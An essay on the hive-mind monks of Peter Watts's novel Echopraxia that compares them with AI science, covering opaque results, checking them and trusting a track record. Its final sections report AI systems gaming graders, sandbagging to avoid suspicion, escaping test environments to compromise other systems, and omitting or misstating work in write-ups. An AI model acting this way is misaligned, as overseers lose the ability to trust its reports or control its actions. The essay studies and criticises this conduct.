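# Peter Watts's Echopraxia and the Bicameral Order: using science that no human understands

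## The novel and its order of monks

*Echopraxia* is a science-fiction novel that the Canadian writer Peter Watts published in 2014. Some of its most important characters are the monks of the Bicameral Order, who join their brains into a single mind and get physics out of it. The physics works. Other people license it and give the monks Nobel prizes for it, and nobody outside the Order can follow how the monks arrived at it. That makes the Order a ready parable for science done by artificial intelligence, though the original is odder than a one-line summary suggests. (What follows gives away the whole plot, including the ending.)

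Watts took a doctorate in zoology in 1991 and worked as a marine-mammal biologist, according to the short biography in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2020). *Echopraxia* is a "sidequel" to his *Blindsight* (2006), with events that run alongside those of the first book. In *Blindsight*, a ship named *Theseus* flies to the edge of the solar system and meets aliens that are extremely intelligent but apparently not conscious. Watts told readers in a 2014 question-and-answer, excerpted on the Tor/Forge Blog, that he didn't believe the book's thesis about consciousness when he wrote it, but couldn't think of anything an intelligent creature needed consciousness for.

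That voyage was a response to an event on 13 February 2082 that is the background to both novels. Some sixty-two thousand objects of unknown origin (sixty-four thousand in a companion story) burned up over the Earth in a perfect grid, broadcasting as they went. Most people assume that something out there was taking a picture. The main action of *Echopraxia* takes place fourteen years later, in 2096, according to *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Peter Watts*. By then, soldiers carry a switch that turns off their self-awareness in combat, and scientists have revived vampires, an extinct human subspecies with superb pattern recognition and a tendency to fatal seizures at the sight of right angles. Watts calls a person without cognitive enhancements a "baseline", and his viewpoint character, the field biologist Daniel Brüks, is one.

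Baselines in this world have already lost most of science to machines. In the opening chapters, available on Worlds Without End's *Echopraxia* page, machines scan the sky, probe the atom, choose the questions and design the experiments. People think about the answers, which they prefer to call analysis. Brüks is a holdout who traps animals in the Oregon desert and cuts them open to look for parasites, reasoning that if he misidentifies something he has only himself to blame. Even he carries a genetic barcode reader, and it fails to identify a garter snake because so much engineered DNA has leaked into wild animals. So even apart from the monks' work, ordinary people don't understand most science. The monks are a second outside source of answers, this one made up of human beings.

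### How the Order produces a result

In the opening chapters, readers learn about the method mostly from Brüks, who is repeating what he has heard and thinks much of it is rubbish. Other scenes and the companion story supply some of the missing details.

The Order first changes an initiate's brain by altering chemical tags on the DNA of certain connecting neurons. The cells turn cancerous and proliferate, which multiplies every circuit a thousandfold. Wolfe singles out the line "They'd turned their brains into cancer." According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, it isn't clear whether the initiate survives the process or a new person emerges.

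The altered brains then connect through what Brüks describes as a kind of radio grown from living tissue. It links separate brains as the corpus callosum, a bundle of fibres, links the two halves of one brain. The Order uses tissue partly to get around a ban on brain-to-brain interfaces, which lawmakers drafted with devices in mind. In the companion story, *The Colonel* (2014), the Order's spokeswoman argues that redrafting the ban won't help because brains rewire themselves with every idle thought, so a law against editing the cortex would have to outlaw being alive.

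The result is a hive mind, a single mind whose thoughts no member holds alone. The spokeswoman insists that it isn't a committee. Its members don't exist as separate people while the hive is running, and she compares them to the two hemispheres of the reader's own brain. If one hemisphere were anaesthetised, the other would carry on as a slightly different person, yet nobody thinks the two are prisoners of the whole brain the rest of the time.

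Ordinary brains see faces in clouds and divine anger in thunderstorms, an error called pareidolia. The Order has amplified the faculty behind this error until it works on the border between insight and hallucination, where supposedly only the Bicamerals can tell real patterns from false ones. Their whole method depends on this step, and Brüks can explain only the amplification, which is easy enough to imagine. He has no account of how a monk rejects the thousand faces in the clouds and keeps the one law of nature.

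The monks deliver their results by speaking in tongues, rolling on the floor and howling while acolytes take notes. Brüks sees a minor episode on his first night in the monastery, when a monk with glowing eyes blocks his way, croaks a few syllables and collapses, his fingers stabbing at an imaginary keyboard. Brüks's guide drops to the floor to listen. She tells him afterwards that nobody can control when the rapture comes or to whom, and that you don't want to miss it because it could be time travel, for all anyone knows.

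The notes lead to publications, patents and prizes. The monks have somehow rewritten the amplituhedron, a geometric object that real physicists use to calculate how particles scatter. The armed forces licensed the monks' cryptography for more than ten years. According to TV Tropes, the Order paid three times the market price for an interplanetary freighter and hardly noticed the expense. Brüks thinks the official explanation of all this is nonsense, but concedes that he can't argue with the Nobels. *An Enemy Within*, a fictional Vatican report that Watts wrote for his website, grudgingly acknowledges the same success.

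### The translators

Someone has to translate the howling into something a baseline can use. The novel's word for this person is "synthesist", or in slang "jargonaut", and Brüks thinks of them as glorified translators whose customers still only half understand what they get. The narrator of *Blindsight* has this job, and Brüks's guide at the monastery, Lianna Lutterodt, does something close to it. Asked whether she understood the collapsed monk, she says "Kinda." When Brüks asks whether she is a synthesist, she says not exactly, because synthesists are generalists, like rats, and she is more of a koala. Matt Hilliard, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, puts the Order's interpreters in the same class as the narrator of *Blindsight*. That is roughly right, though Lutterodt's answer suggests that she can read this one hive and perhaps no other.

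The interpreter's "kinda" matters because baseline scientists have no better way to learn the Bicamerals' ideas. A Bicameral idea reaches them through a monk who can't choose when to speak, a note-taker, and an interpreter who follows some of it.

Lutterodt says the monks need her because a brain can be good at the very small or at everyday life, but not both. Quantum mechanics comes as naturally to the monks as the flight of a ball does to other people, but they are very bad with balls and would have trouble crossing a busy street. She offers this as proof that they are harmless while on a tour to win goodwill for the Order, and she is speaking to an officer whose job is to decide whether they are.

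The officer is Colonel Jim Moore, and the conversation is the centre of *The Colonel*, which came out online a few weeks before the novel. Moore is surveying hive minds as a military threat. In the first scene, thirteen attackers get past the guns of an industrial site in Ecuador and then become a single mind. Moore gasses them and never finds out what they were after. Then he goes to question Lutterodt, who gives him a faint transmission that may come from *Theseus*, the ship on which his son was serving. Moore has strong professional reasons to refuse it. At the end of the story, he sends his car home and walks into the desert towards the monastery, where he appears in *Echopraxia*.

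### What Watts cites

Watts closed the novel with an essay and a long list of references, 139 notes by Wolfe's count. One section of the essay explains what the Order did to its members' brains to create the hive mind, and why. Hilliard found this section more interesting than much of the story and complained that very little of it had reached the story itself. The research on religion that Watts draws on concerns what belief is good for, and Wolfe notes that the novel discusses supernatural beliefs at length as biologically useful adaptations. That science is respectable, but it supports less than the plot needs, because a belief can help people survive without giving them any true knowledge of particles.

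The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that science has no universal method that would entitle it to rank above religion. A 2018 blog post, *Blindsight & Echopraxia by Peter Watts*, connects this argument to the novel and reports that Watts apparently didn't know Feyerabend's work when he wrote it.

In *Peter Watts*, an interview with the reader John Knych and his book club, Watts said that a novelist can find a peer-reviewed paper to back almost any premise, and that he includes bibliographies to protect himself from nitpickers. He wants to suppose that something is true and see where it leads. His notes show that the Order grew out of real neuroscience, but they aren't evidence that a Bicameral mind could exist, or that it would be right if it did.

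### What happens to the monks, and to Brüks

Brüks is in the desert because he is in disgrace. Terrorists turned his team's work into a weapon and killed thousands of people. One night something starts switching off his traps in a line that leads to his camp, and he assumes that a victim's family has sent soldiers after him. He flees to the monastery and, just before he reaches it, realises that the soldiers are after the monks. The soldiers are zombies, people with no working consciousness, and they belong to Valerie, a vampire who has escaped from a research laboratory. The monks power their monastery with an artificial tornado, which they release from its base and send across the desert.

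The fullest synopsis of the rest is a reader's review on the discussion forum The Motte. The monks and Valerie come to terms. But the battle has badly frightened baselines in the military, who release an engineered virus that kills most of the monks. The survivors escape in their freighter, the *Crown of Thorns*, with Valerie, Moore, Lutterodt and a pilot named Rakshi Sengupta. Brüks goes too, because he has seen enough to be worth interrogating. When baselines attack again, the monks break the ship in two and blow up the engine half so that the pursuers will think everyone is dead. *Jewels and Cataracts*, Watts's own look back at the book, confirms the desert war, the plague, the escape and the attack on the ship.

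Their destination is Icarus, a power station close to the sun that supplies a fifth of the world's energy. Something that looks like a slime mould has come down the line from *Theseus* and started to grow there. Brüks names it Portia, after a spider that solves problems too big for its brain by working through them in pieces and saving each result for the next step, because its mind works the same way. The monks think it may be the face of God. They see the universe as a computation with physics as its operating system, and God as a virus that breaks the rules. They haven't decided whether they have come to worship this virus or remove it.

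Portia turns out to have spread through the entire station, and closes the walls on the party inside. In the confusion Valerie kills the remaining monks. Moore locks her out and drops Icarus into the sun, which leaves Earth short of power and, in Watts's phrase, hits "the world's reset button".

It doesn't get rid of Portia, which is growing inside Brüks. Back in Oregon, he becomes quicker and cleverer as Portia takes his conscious mind apart. Valerie, who has ridden home on the outside of the ship, injects him with something that should make Portia cure her species of its inability to cooperate, and Portia uses Brüks's hands to kill her. When he understands what he is carrying, he jumps off a cliff. The fall kills him, and Portia gets the body up and walks it towards other people.

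### Did the monks plan this?

The monks certainly didn't control what happened. All of them aboard the *Crown of Thorns* die, and according to a reading on The Motte, Valerie staged the opening battle so that panicking baselines would cripple the Order for her. Their foresight doesn't look godlike at Icarus either. Brüks realises that Portia is taking samples of the humans along a line, as he does with a patch of desert, and according to TV Tropes the hive realises it at the same moment. But the monks did have an escape ship and a plan for Icarus ready before the second attack. They also forecast well in *The Colonel*, though only the behaviour of one lonely man, Moore. They predict that he will come asking questions, and they have the bait ready.

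Readers interpret the rest differently. The reviewer on The Motte thinks the monks were improvising: they couldn't have known what was on Icarus, however clever they were, and infected Brüks once they saw what Portia could do. The novel never states outright that they infected him, and TV Tropes attributes the infection to the monks in one entry and to Valerie's needle in another. Elsewhere on TV Tropes, the theory is that the Order foresaw its own end and lost on purpose so that its work would outlive it. This second theory fits the events, but it would fit almost any others too, since any disaster can be interpreted as a sacrifice.

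The reviewers at Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly both had trouble telling the schemes from the catastrophes. Watts intended some of this confusion. In *Jewels and Cataracts* he wrote that readers should finish the book knowing what had happened and able to explain the monks' conduct in at least two ways, and he took the blame if they couldn't follow the events. He had described the underlying problem in a Reddit answer quoted in the 2018 blog post. If he explains a posthuman plan so that readers understand it, the planners can't be that clever, but if he says it is beyond readers' understanding, he can use that as an excuse for any weakness in the plot.

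## The case for using results that work

The monks' plans are unclear, but their physics works. The argument for using it is that nobody has ever fully understood physics, and people rely on it because it correctly predicts what will happen. The monks' results give better predictions, so anyone who relies on ordinary physics should be willing to rely on theirs too.

Watts has the Order's enemies argue for using results that work. *Echopraxia* opens with an extract, reproduced by Worlds Without End, from *An Enemy Within*, a fictional Vatican report written by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2093. The academicians say that all science is correlation, because an equation relates one quantity to another but always has a black box underneath it. (Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the strength of the attraction between two bodies, but not the reason they attract.) They cite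 "Saint Herbert", presumably the novelist Frank Herbert, for the idea that every proof rests on something unproved. They conclude that only predictive power separates science from faith, and that scientific ideas win "not because they are true, but simply because they work." The academicians then admit that the Order's faith-based methods consistently predict better than conventional science, and that nobody knows how.

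The admission carries some weight because it goes against the academicians' own interests. The Church had left the physical world to science in return for peace, and a sect barely fifty years old has now wrecked that arrangement. The academicians would surely have preferred to call the Order's record a fraud. They are less impartial about science, since a Church that lost the argument over the physical world has every reason to call science merely useful.

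The academicians are right that people needn't know why a law holds before they use it, but that doesn't show that people lose nothing when they can't follow the steps to an answer either. Newton's physics doesn't explain why its law of gravity holds, but a student can start from the law and work out the path of a comet that nobody has seen before. With the Order, people can't follow any of the reasoning and get only the answer.

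### Lutterodt's hill

Lianna Lutterodt, the Order's spokeswoman, addresses a different worry, that speaking in tongues looks like a terrible way to do physics. In *The Colonel* she tells a talk-show host that scientists are like people who climbed a hill because each step let them see farther, and who have stood at the top for a few centuries. From there they can see another tribe dancing above the clouds, which might be a mirage, a trick, or people standing on a higher peak whose slopes are hidden in cloud. Every step towards the tribe leads downhill, so the scientists keep turning back. They are stuck on a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it but perhaps much lower than something far away. To reach the higher peak, they would have to cross the valley and leave behind the tools that got them up the hill.

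This is correct as a point about searching. Anyone who accepts only improvements will stop at the first peak, and a better method can look worse for a long time. So "this is worse than what we have" isn't a decisive objection to a new method, but it isn't a recommendation either. Many changes for the worse never lead to anything better, and an astrologer could make the same argument. Lutterodt acknowledges that the promised improvement could be an illusion but offers no way to rule that out, and the tools she wants people to leave behind presumably include the ones they would use to check.

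People who can't understand the Order's science have to judge it partly by results they can see, which in the story means the patents and the prizes. A lieutenant watching the broadcast with Colonel Moore scoffs that you don't build a better brain chip by speaking in tongues. Moore agrees that what the monks do isn't science, and says they don't pretend it is, but he finds it "hard to argue with the patents". The monks own half the patent office, and Lutterodt says that baselines do very well out of whatever the Order releases.

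This is decent evidence. A patent alone shows little, but customers licensed the monks' cryptography for a decade and could try to break it. But the evidence covers only the kinds of result that outsiders have been able to test, so the patents are a much weaker guide to whether the monks are right about a new subject.

### The same argument about AI

Writers on AI and science are now having this argument about real machines. The three essays below don't mention Watts, but they discuss the same question of what to do with answers that work even though nobody can understand them.

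The economics writer Noah Smith supports using results that work even when no one understands them. In *The Third Magic* (Noahpinion, 2023), he describes two great ways people gained power over the world. One was recording what they had learned, and the other was science, which finds simple laws that hold even where nobody has looked. Such laws have mostly not been found for language, minds and economies. AI may be a third way, because a large model can pick up regularities that are real but too complicated to write down. Smith draws on the statistician Leo Breiman, who showed in 2001 that opaque models predicted better than interpretable ones in a number of fields. Both men think the aim of knowledge is control, and that understanding matters mainly as a means to it.

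Smith's most striking example is a neural network that Khachiyan and colleagues used to predict local economic growth from daytime satellite images. It accounted for 32 to 46 per cent of the variation in growth over a decade among squares of land one or two kilometres across, three to four times as much as the night-time images of lights that economists usually use.

Smith admits that without laws, nobody can tell in advance where a model will fail. When he reposted the essay, he asked the AI model GPT-5 for comments, and its reply included some conditions that his argument needed. According to the reply, black-box prediction can replace understanding where conditions are fairly stable, feedback is quick and cheap, failures aren't catastrophic, and users are adjusting a system rather than redesigning it. The reply listed aviation safety among the cases that still require theory.

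The most natural defence of relying on a track record is that air passengers already do it. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks whether people get on a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. Passengers obviously rely on the record, but it is as good as it is because engineers understand the physics and can work out from a crash what to change. This defence is awkward to apply to the Bicamerals' customers, because they have no one outside the monastery who understands the science.

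The computational biologist Matthew Carter gives examples that fit better in *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay. The best chess engines make moves that no human fully understands, but grandmasters study them and play better as a result. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than seventy years, though researchers still can't fully explain how it works.

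Yet Carter comes down on the other side. A discovery is useful only once it becomes a therapy, a material or a policy, he argues, and that means passing through laboratories, clinics and regulators run by people, so "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." He fears that good findings will lie stranded in a flood of machine output, and wants a "translation layer" between AI science and the human kind, which is more or less the job of the novel's jargonauts. (The fiction he cites is by Vernor Vinge, Steven Peck and Jorge Luis Borges.)

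Metformin looks like a counterexample to Carter's own claim. He answers that the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials. He is right, but that work produced evidence that the drug is effective and tolerably safe without fully explaining how it works. A doctor only has to be able to read the claim and the trial, so a Bicameral result in the form "give patients this, then measure that" could reach the clinic the same way.

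The best objection is in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* The essay concedes that the public will probably be fine with cures that arrive without understanding. American taxpayers spend some 250 times as much on the two big science agencies as on the national arts endowment, presumably because they want cures. But a model can predict well without having learned the underlying law. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on the results. The model forecast the planets' positions very accurately. When the researchers fine-tuned it to give the gravitational forces, it produced nonsense, and the law of gravity it implied changed with the subset of data they examined. It had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb that worked for every solar system in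 its training data. The essay argues that such rules are enough to track points of light across the sky but not to send a rocket to the moon.

Epicycles had the same weakness. Astronomers used these circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions for a thousand years, and according to the essay, Newton barely improved on their accuracy. But his one law also covered falling apples and the tides.

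A defender of the Order can accept all of this. Newton's law covers apples and tides as well as planets, so it has more predictive power than epicycles if we count cases unlike those astronomers built the epicycles to fit. Counting those cases keeps the academicians' standard of predictive power but makes it harder to meet. The Order still does fairly well, having produced results in both particle physics and cryptography.

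A predictor may have no law, like Vafa's model, or it may have a law it can't explain to anyone else, as the monks are meant to have with their supposed feel for quantum mechanics. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind they were dealing with. Vafa's team could see that the forces were nonsense because they already knew Newton's answer.

### Three AI results from 2026

None of this matters much if people can check the answer for themselves. A person can check a result without understanding it, as Fortnow found as a graduate student in 1985. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had verified every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He found the intuition years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of the same result. He gave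 up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, and trusts their authors and whoever has read them properly. So mathematicians were using results they couldn't follow long before AI, though somebody could follow those results.

The easiest AI result to check is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, and the conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map in three dimensions that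 isn't. It sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two parts. The first is a short calculation showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The second is to put in the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) and see that both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map can't be reversed. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero. Anyone can do the rest with a pencil, and the check is the same whether the map came from a professor, a machine or a Bicameral monk.

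The check doesn't explain why such a map should exist. For formulas of this size to have a constant determinant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust. Tao says the example looks like a "massive miracle" and is very unlikely to be found by brute force. Someone later explained it geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation to rely on as few coincidences as possible, though he admits that a few remarkable ones remain. The two-dimensional case is still open.

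The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a full proof, and much harder to check by hand. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent is roughly n multiplied by log log n/√(log n). That multiplier shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly, so it eventually falls below any fixed c above zero.

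The paper came with a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in the language Lean. A program verifies every step of such a proof, which leaves people to confirm that the theorem statement means what they think it means. Getting an argument into this form can be laborious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step that he left out of an earlier write-up because it was so obvious, but that is very complicated to formalise. He was explaining why another of OpenAI's proofs had no Lean version, but OpenAI released one before he could publish the post.

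Fortnow accepted the refutation within days, and people quickly came to understand it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he wrote that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that the hypothesis was "toast". By then Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, the applied mathematician John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They used ChatGPT heavily to study the problem and explore approaches, but the main ideas were their own.

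They may not manage it every time. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in one night. A computer can check proofs at that rate if they are in Lean, but there aren't enough people like O'Donnell to digest them all, and Carter worries about the resulting pile-up.

The refutation is also an odd fit for Smith's idea that knowledge is for control, because it gives no faster way to solve the problems people actually have. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the method working 3-SAT programs already use. The refutation's main use is to show theorists which of their assumptions were wrong, and they wanted to understand it for that purpose.

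OpenAI's protein designs, by contrast, are meant to do something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) announced that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 per cent, though hit rates depend a lot on the targets. The models did better at redesigning parts of existing antibodies, where 128 of 182 new sequences bound in one test and 179 of 272 in another.

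Checking here means making the protein and measuring whether it sticks. Nearly nine in ten of the designs from scratch failed, but the method is still useful because the laboratory throws out the failures before anyone depends on them. It is harder to say whether people understand the successes. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow it. That is more of an explanation than Brüks ever gets. But a protein can bind for a reason its designer didn't have in mind, and a binding test can't detect the difference. The test also doesn't show whether the protein would be safe or useful in a patient. That would take further, slower experiments.

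### When the check comes late

OpenAI's earlier announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), notes that ideas in mathematics and physics can often be evaluated without physical experiments, while biology depends on experiments that take time and money. To address this, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks built an automated laboratory in which the model proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Such automation helps when lab work is the slow part, but much less when the delay comes from processes in the world that a lab can't speed up.

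A forecast of ten years' economic growth takes ten years to check. Advice is even harder to check, because following it changes what happens, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had ignored it. GPT-5 raised a version of this problem in its comments on Smith's essay: a model may have learned that roads and growth occur together, yet be no guide to whether building a road would cause growth. People would find out only after the road was built.

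Lutterodt seems to distinguish between doing science and deciding policy. She assures Moore that Bicameral hives don't make laws or set policies and that they "keep their eyes on nature". On those terms the case for using their work is strong, at least where a baseline can test it. But the people aboard the *Crown of Thorns* are staking their lives on the monks' judgement about what to do at Icarus, not on their physics. By the time the results of that judgement are known, the monks are dead and Portia is already growing inside Brüks.

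## The case for withholding trust from a mind no one can follow

Colonel Jim Moore worries in *The Colonel* about what the monks want. He never disputes that their results work, but a patented invention that works as described is no evidence of its inventors' motives.

His distrust comes largely from the hive mind in Ecuador. The site there pumps sulphates into the stratosphere through a long hose held up by a balloon. The thirteen attackers crawl to its fence smeared with mud and contorted into odd shapes, so that the automatic guns classify them as wildlife, which is illegal to shoot. Moore works out that the mud contains something that eats the hose. But cutting a balloon loose doesn't require a hive mind, so he assumes there is a subtler plan. Capturing one of them wouldn't reveal it, because none of them will know the plan until their brains connect.

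Moore releases poisonous gas as they link up. The new mind sees the trap at once, and two of its bodies fire at metal pipes to spark a fire that will burn off the gas before it reaches the others. Moore briefly thinks this will work, but all thirteen die. He arrived in time only because of a lucky tip-off, and he wonders whether the hive planted it to make him do what he did: "Maybe this was a defeat and he'll never know."

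This suspicion sounds paranoid, but it is partly justified. If an opponent is clever enough to stage its own defeat, a real victory over it looks much the same as a staged one. But nothing Moore could see would count against the suspicion, so he can't use it to decide what to do next.

Moore also has a grievance, because a hive had a large part in the decision to send out *Theseus* with his son aboard. He remembers the experts and officers in the room, himself included, as "a parliament of mice".

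By the time Moore meets Lutterodt, his side has stopped licensing the monks' encryption because someone senior feared back doors, hidden weaknesses that would let the monks read everything. Moore may have had a hand in the decision. Lutterodt says that nothing can touch the Order's algorithms, then corrects herself to say that nothing baseline can. With that correction she concedes Moore's point. Ten years of failed attacks by baselines would show that baselines can't break the code, but those attacks wouldn't expose a back door built by cleverer people.

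### Lutterodt's replies

Lutterodt's first reply is that people are frightened when something they can't understand controls their lives, however sensible its decisions are. She says the Order has no such control because it makes no laws and sets no policies. But Moore has already realized that the monks own so many patents that they could legally wreck the world economy overnight just by releasing what they have.

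She answers that he should be thankful the monks hold the patents, because they don't care about profit and anyone else would have released everything by now for one quarter's earnings. She says that they keep to themselves and bother no one, and that she lives with them and they haven't crushed her yet. Moore replies that she may feel safe sleeping beside giants who haven't rolled over, but that this doesn't guarantee they never will.

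He thinks the monks could be dangerous without being malicious. His example is the Moksha Mind, a hive of eight million people in India. He has seen children wired into it lying in their own filth, covered in bedsores, because the hive cares no more about its members than a person does about one liver cell. Lutterodt says the members want to be free of the self, though she wouldn't choose that for herself. She admits that leaving a hive can drive people mad, but blames bad interfaces, which the monks don't use.

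When she insists that the monks aren't the enemy, Moore says this is what scares him. He could at least hope to understand what an enemy wants, he says, but the Order's ambitions are too big for a human mind.

For her last reply, she peels off a false fingernail containing a data crystal and slides it across the table as a gift. The crystal holds a transmission the monks have decrypted, apparently from the Oort cloud at the edge of the solar system, and perhaps from *Theseus*. Moore's side has listened for such a signal for most of a decade and heard nothing. When he says he can't understand the monks' motives, she offers him one he can understand, telling him "They have compassion."

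Moore may run the crystal through any filter he likes, but he mustn't show it to his superiors. Lutterodt says soldiers would raid every monastery if word got out. She may be right, but her condition also removes the best check. A filter can find a bomb in the file, but to find out whether the signal really came from the ship, Moore would have to ask Mission Control, which she has told him not to do.

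At home he finds what looks like a transponder code, and he has to take most of the analysis on faith. The original was so faint that the monks built the text out of static more than they filtered it out. The text begins with his son's name, and his legs give way.

Moore then tells his wife, who lives in a virtual heaven, and leaves his post. He steals a car and falsifies its logs, sends his own car off as a decoy, and records a message asking his superiors not to look for him. Then he sets out on foot for the monastery with enough food for a one-way trip.

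Moore tells himself that the monks have found his weak spot and made hope out of static, and that even a caveman could have thought of the trick. But it seems absurdly vain to him to suppose that such minds would bother to manipulate a lonely old soldier, so he thinks compassion may be the simplest explanation. This is bad reasoning, because Moore is the officer deciding whether the monks are a threat, which gives them an obvious reason to manipulate him. It's also hard to see why they would pity him if he were too insignificant to manipulate. The story ends with him certain that his son is coming home, and readers never learn whether the monks meant it kindly.

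### What a good record can show

Lutterodt's case rests mostly on the Order's record, since the monks have had every chance to do harm and haven't done it. How much that record should count depends on how a hostile source would have behaved over the same period.

Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly source never gives a bad result and a hostile one does so 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the hostile source gives 100 good results in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The friendly source is certain to do so, so a record of 100 good results multiplies the odds that the source is friendly by about 169, which would satisfy most people.

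If the hostile source also never errs until the stakes are high, both sources are certain to produce the same 100 good results. The record therefore does not change the odds, and a record of 10,000 would not either.

In practice nobody knows which kind of hostile source they might be facing. If one hostile source in ten is the patient kind, 100 good results shift the odds by about 9.5 to 1, and no record of good results, however long, can shift them by more than 10 to 1. The Order's restraint over its patents is better evidence than another working gadget, because the monks passed up a chance to do real damage. But that restraint is evidence of good intent only if a hostile Order would have wanted to do the damage then.

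AI developers face a version of the same problem. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Under that condition, high scores cannot show developers which kind of model they have.

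The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by training two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour far more later in training. The run included no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks,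 so the experiment doesn't show that released models behave this way. Pleasing a grader is also very different from plotting. But the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would score well, so it would have behaved mostly honestly in any test where it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

Some models noticed that they were being tested, which weakens the method in a way Moore would recognise. GPT-5.5 wrote the code that users wanted because it took the conflict for a test. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Developers can at least run such experiments, whereas Moore can't retrain half the monks on forged documents.

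Outsiders may not even see the whole record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting this but complains that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened. Moore is in the same position as these outsiders when Lutterodt assures him that the monks bother no one.

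### Relying on a translator

A person who can follow the monks may still mislead someone who can't. At their lunch, Lutterodt is Moore's only source on what the hive wants. He sees only sincerity in her face, and she may well be sincere, but the hive can choose what she knows, so she could pass on a lie in good faith. When Moore asks whether the monks are sure that the signal is from *Theseus*, she says only that he isn't sure. He is so tempted that he barely notices she hasn't answered.

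AI models now do research and write it up, which makes them their own translators. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. The target was a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

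Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms did little. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and aren't sure whether the models were cheating or confused. The distinction matters little to a reader who depends on the write-up. A translator's omissions are harder to catch than lies because every sentence can be accurate.

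Other tests suggest this wasn't a fluke. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Runs where the agent skipped files without saying so missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Carnegie Mellon University researchers assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

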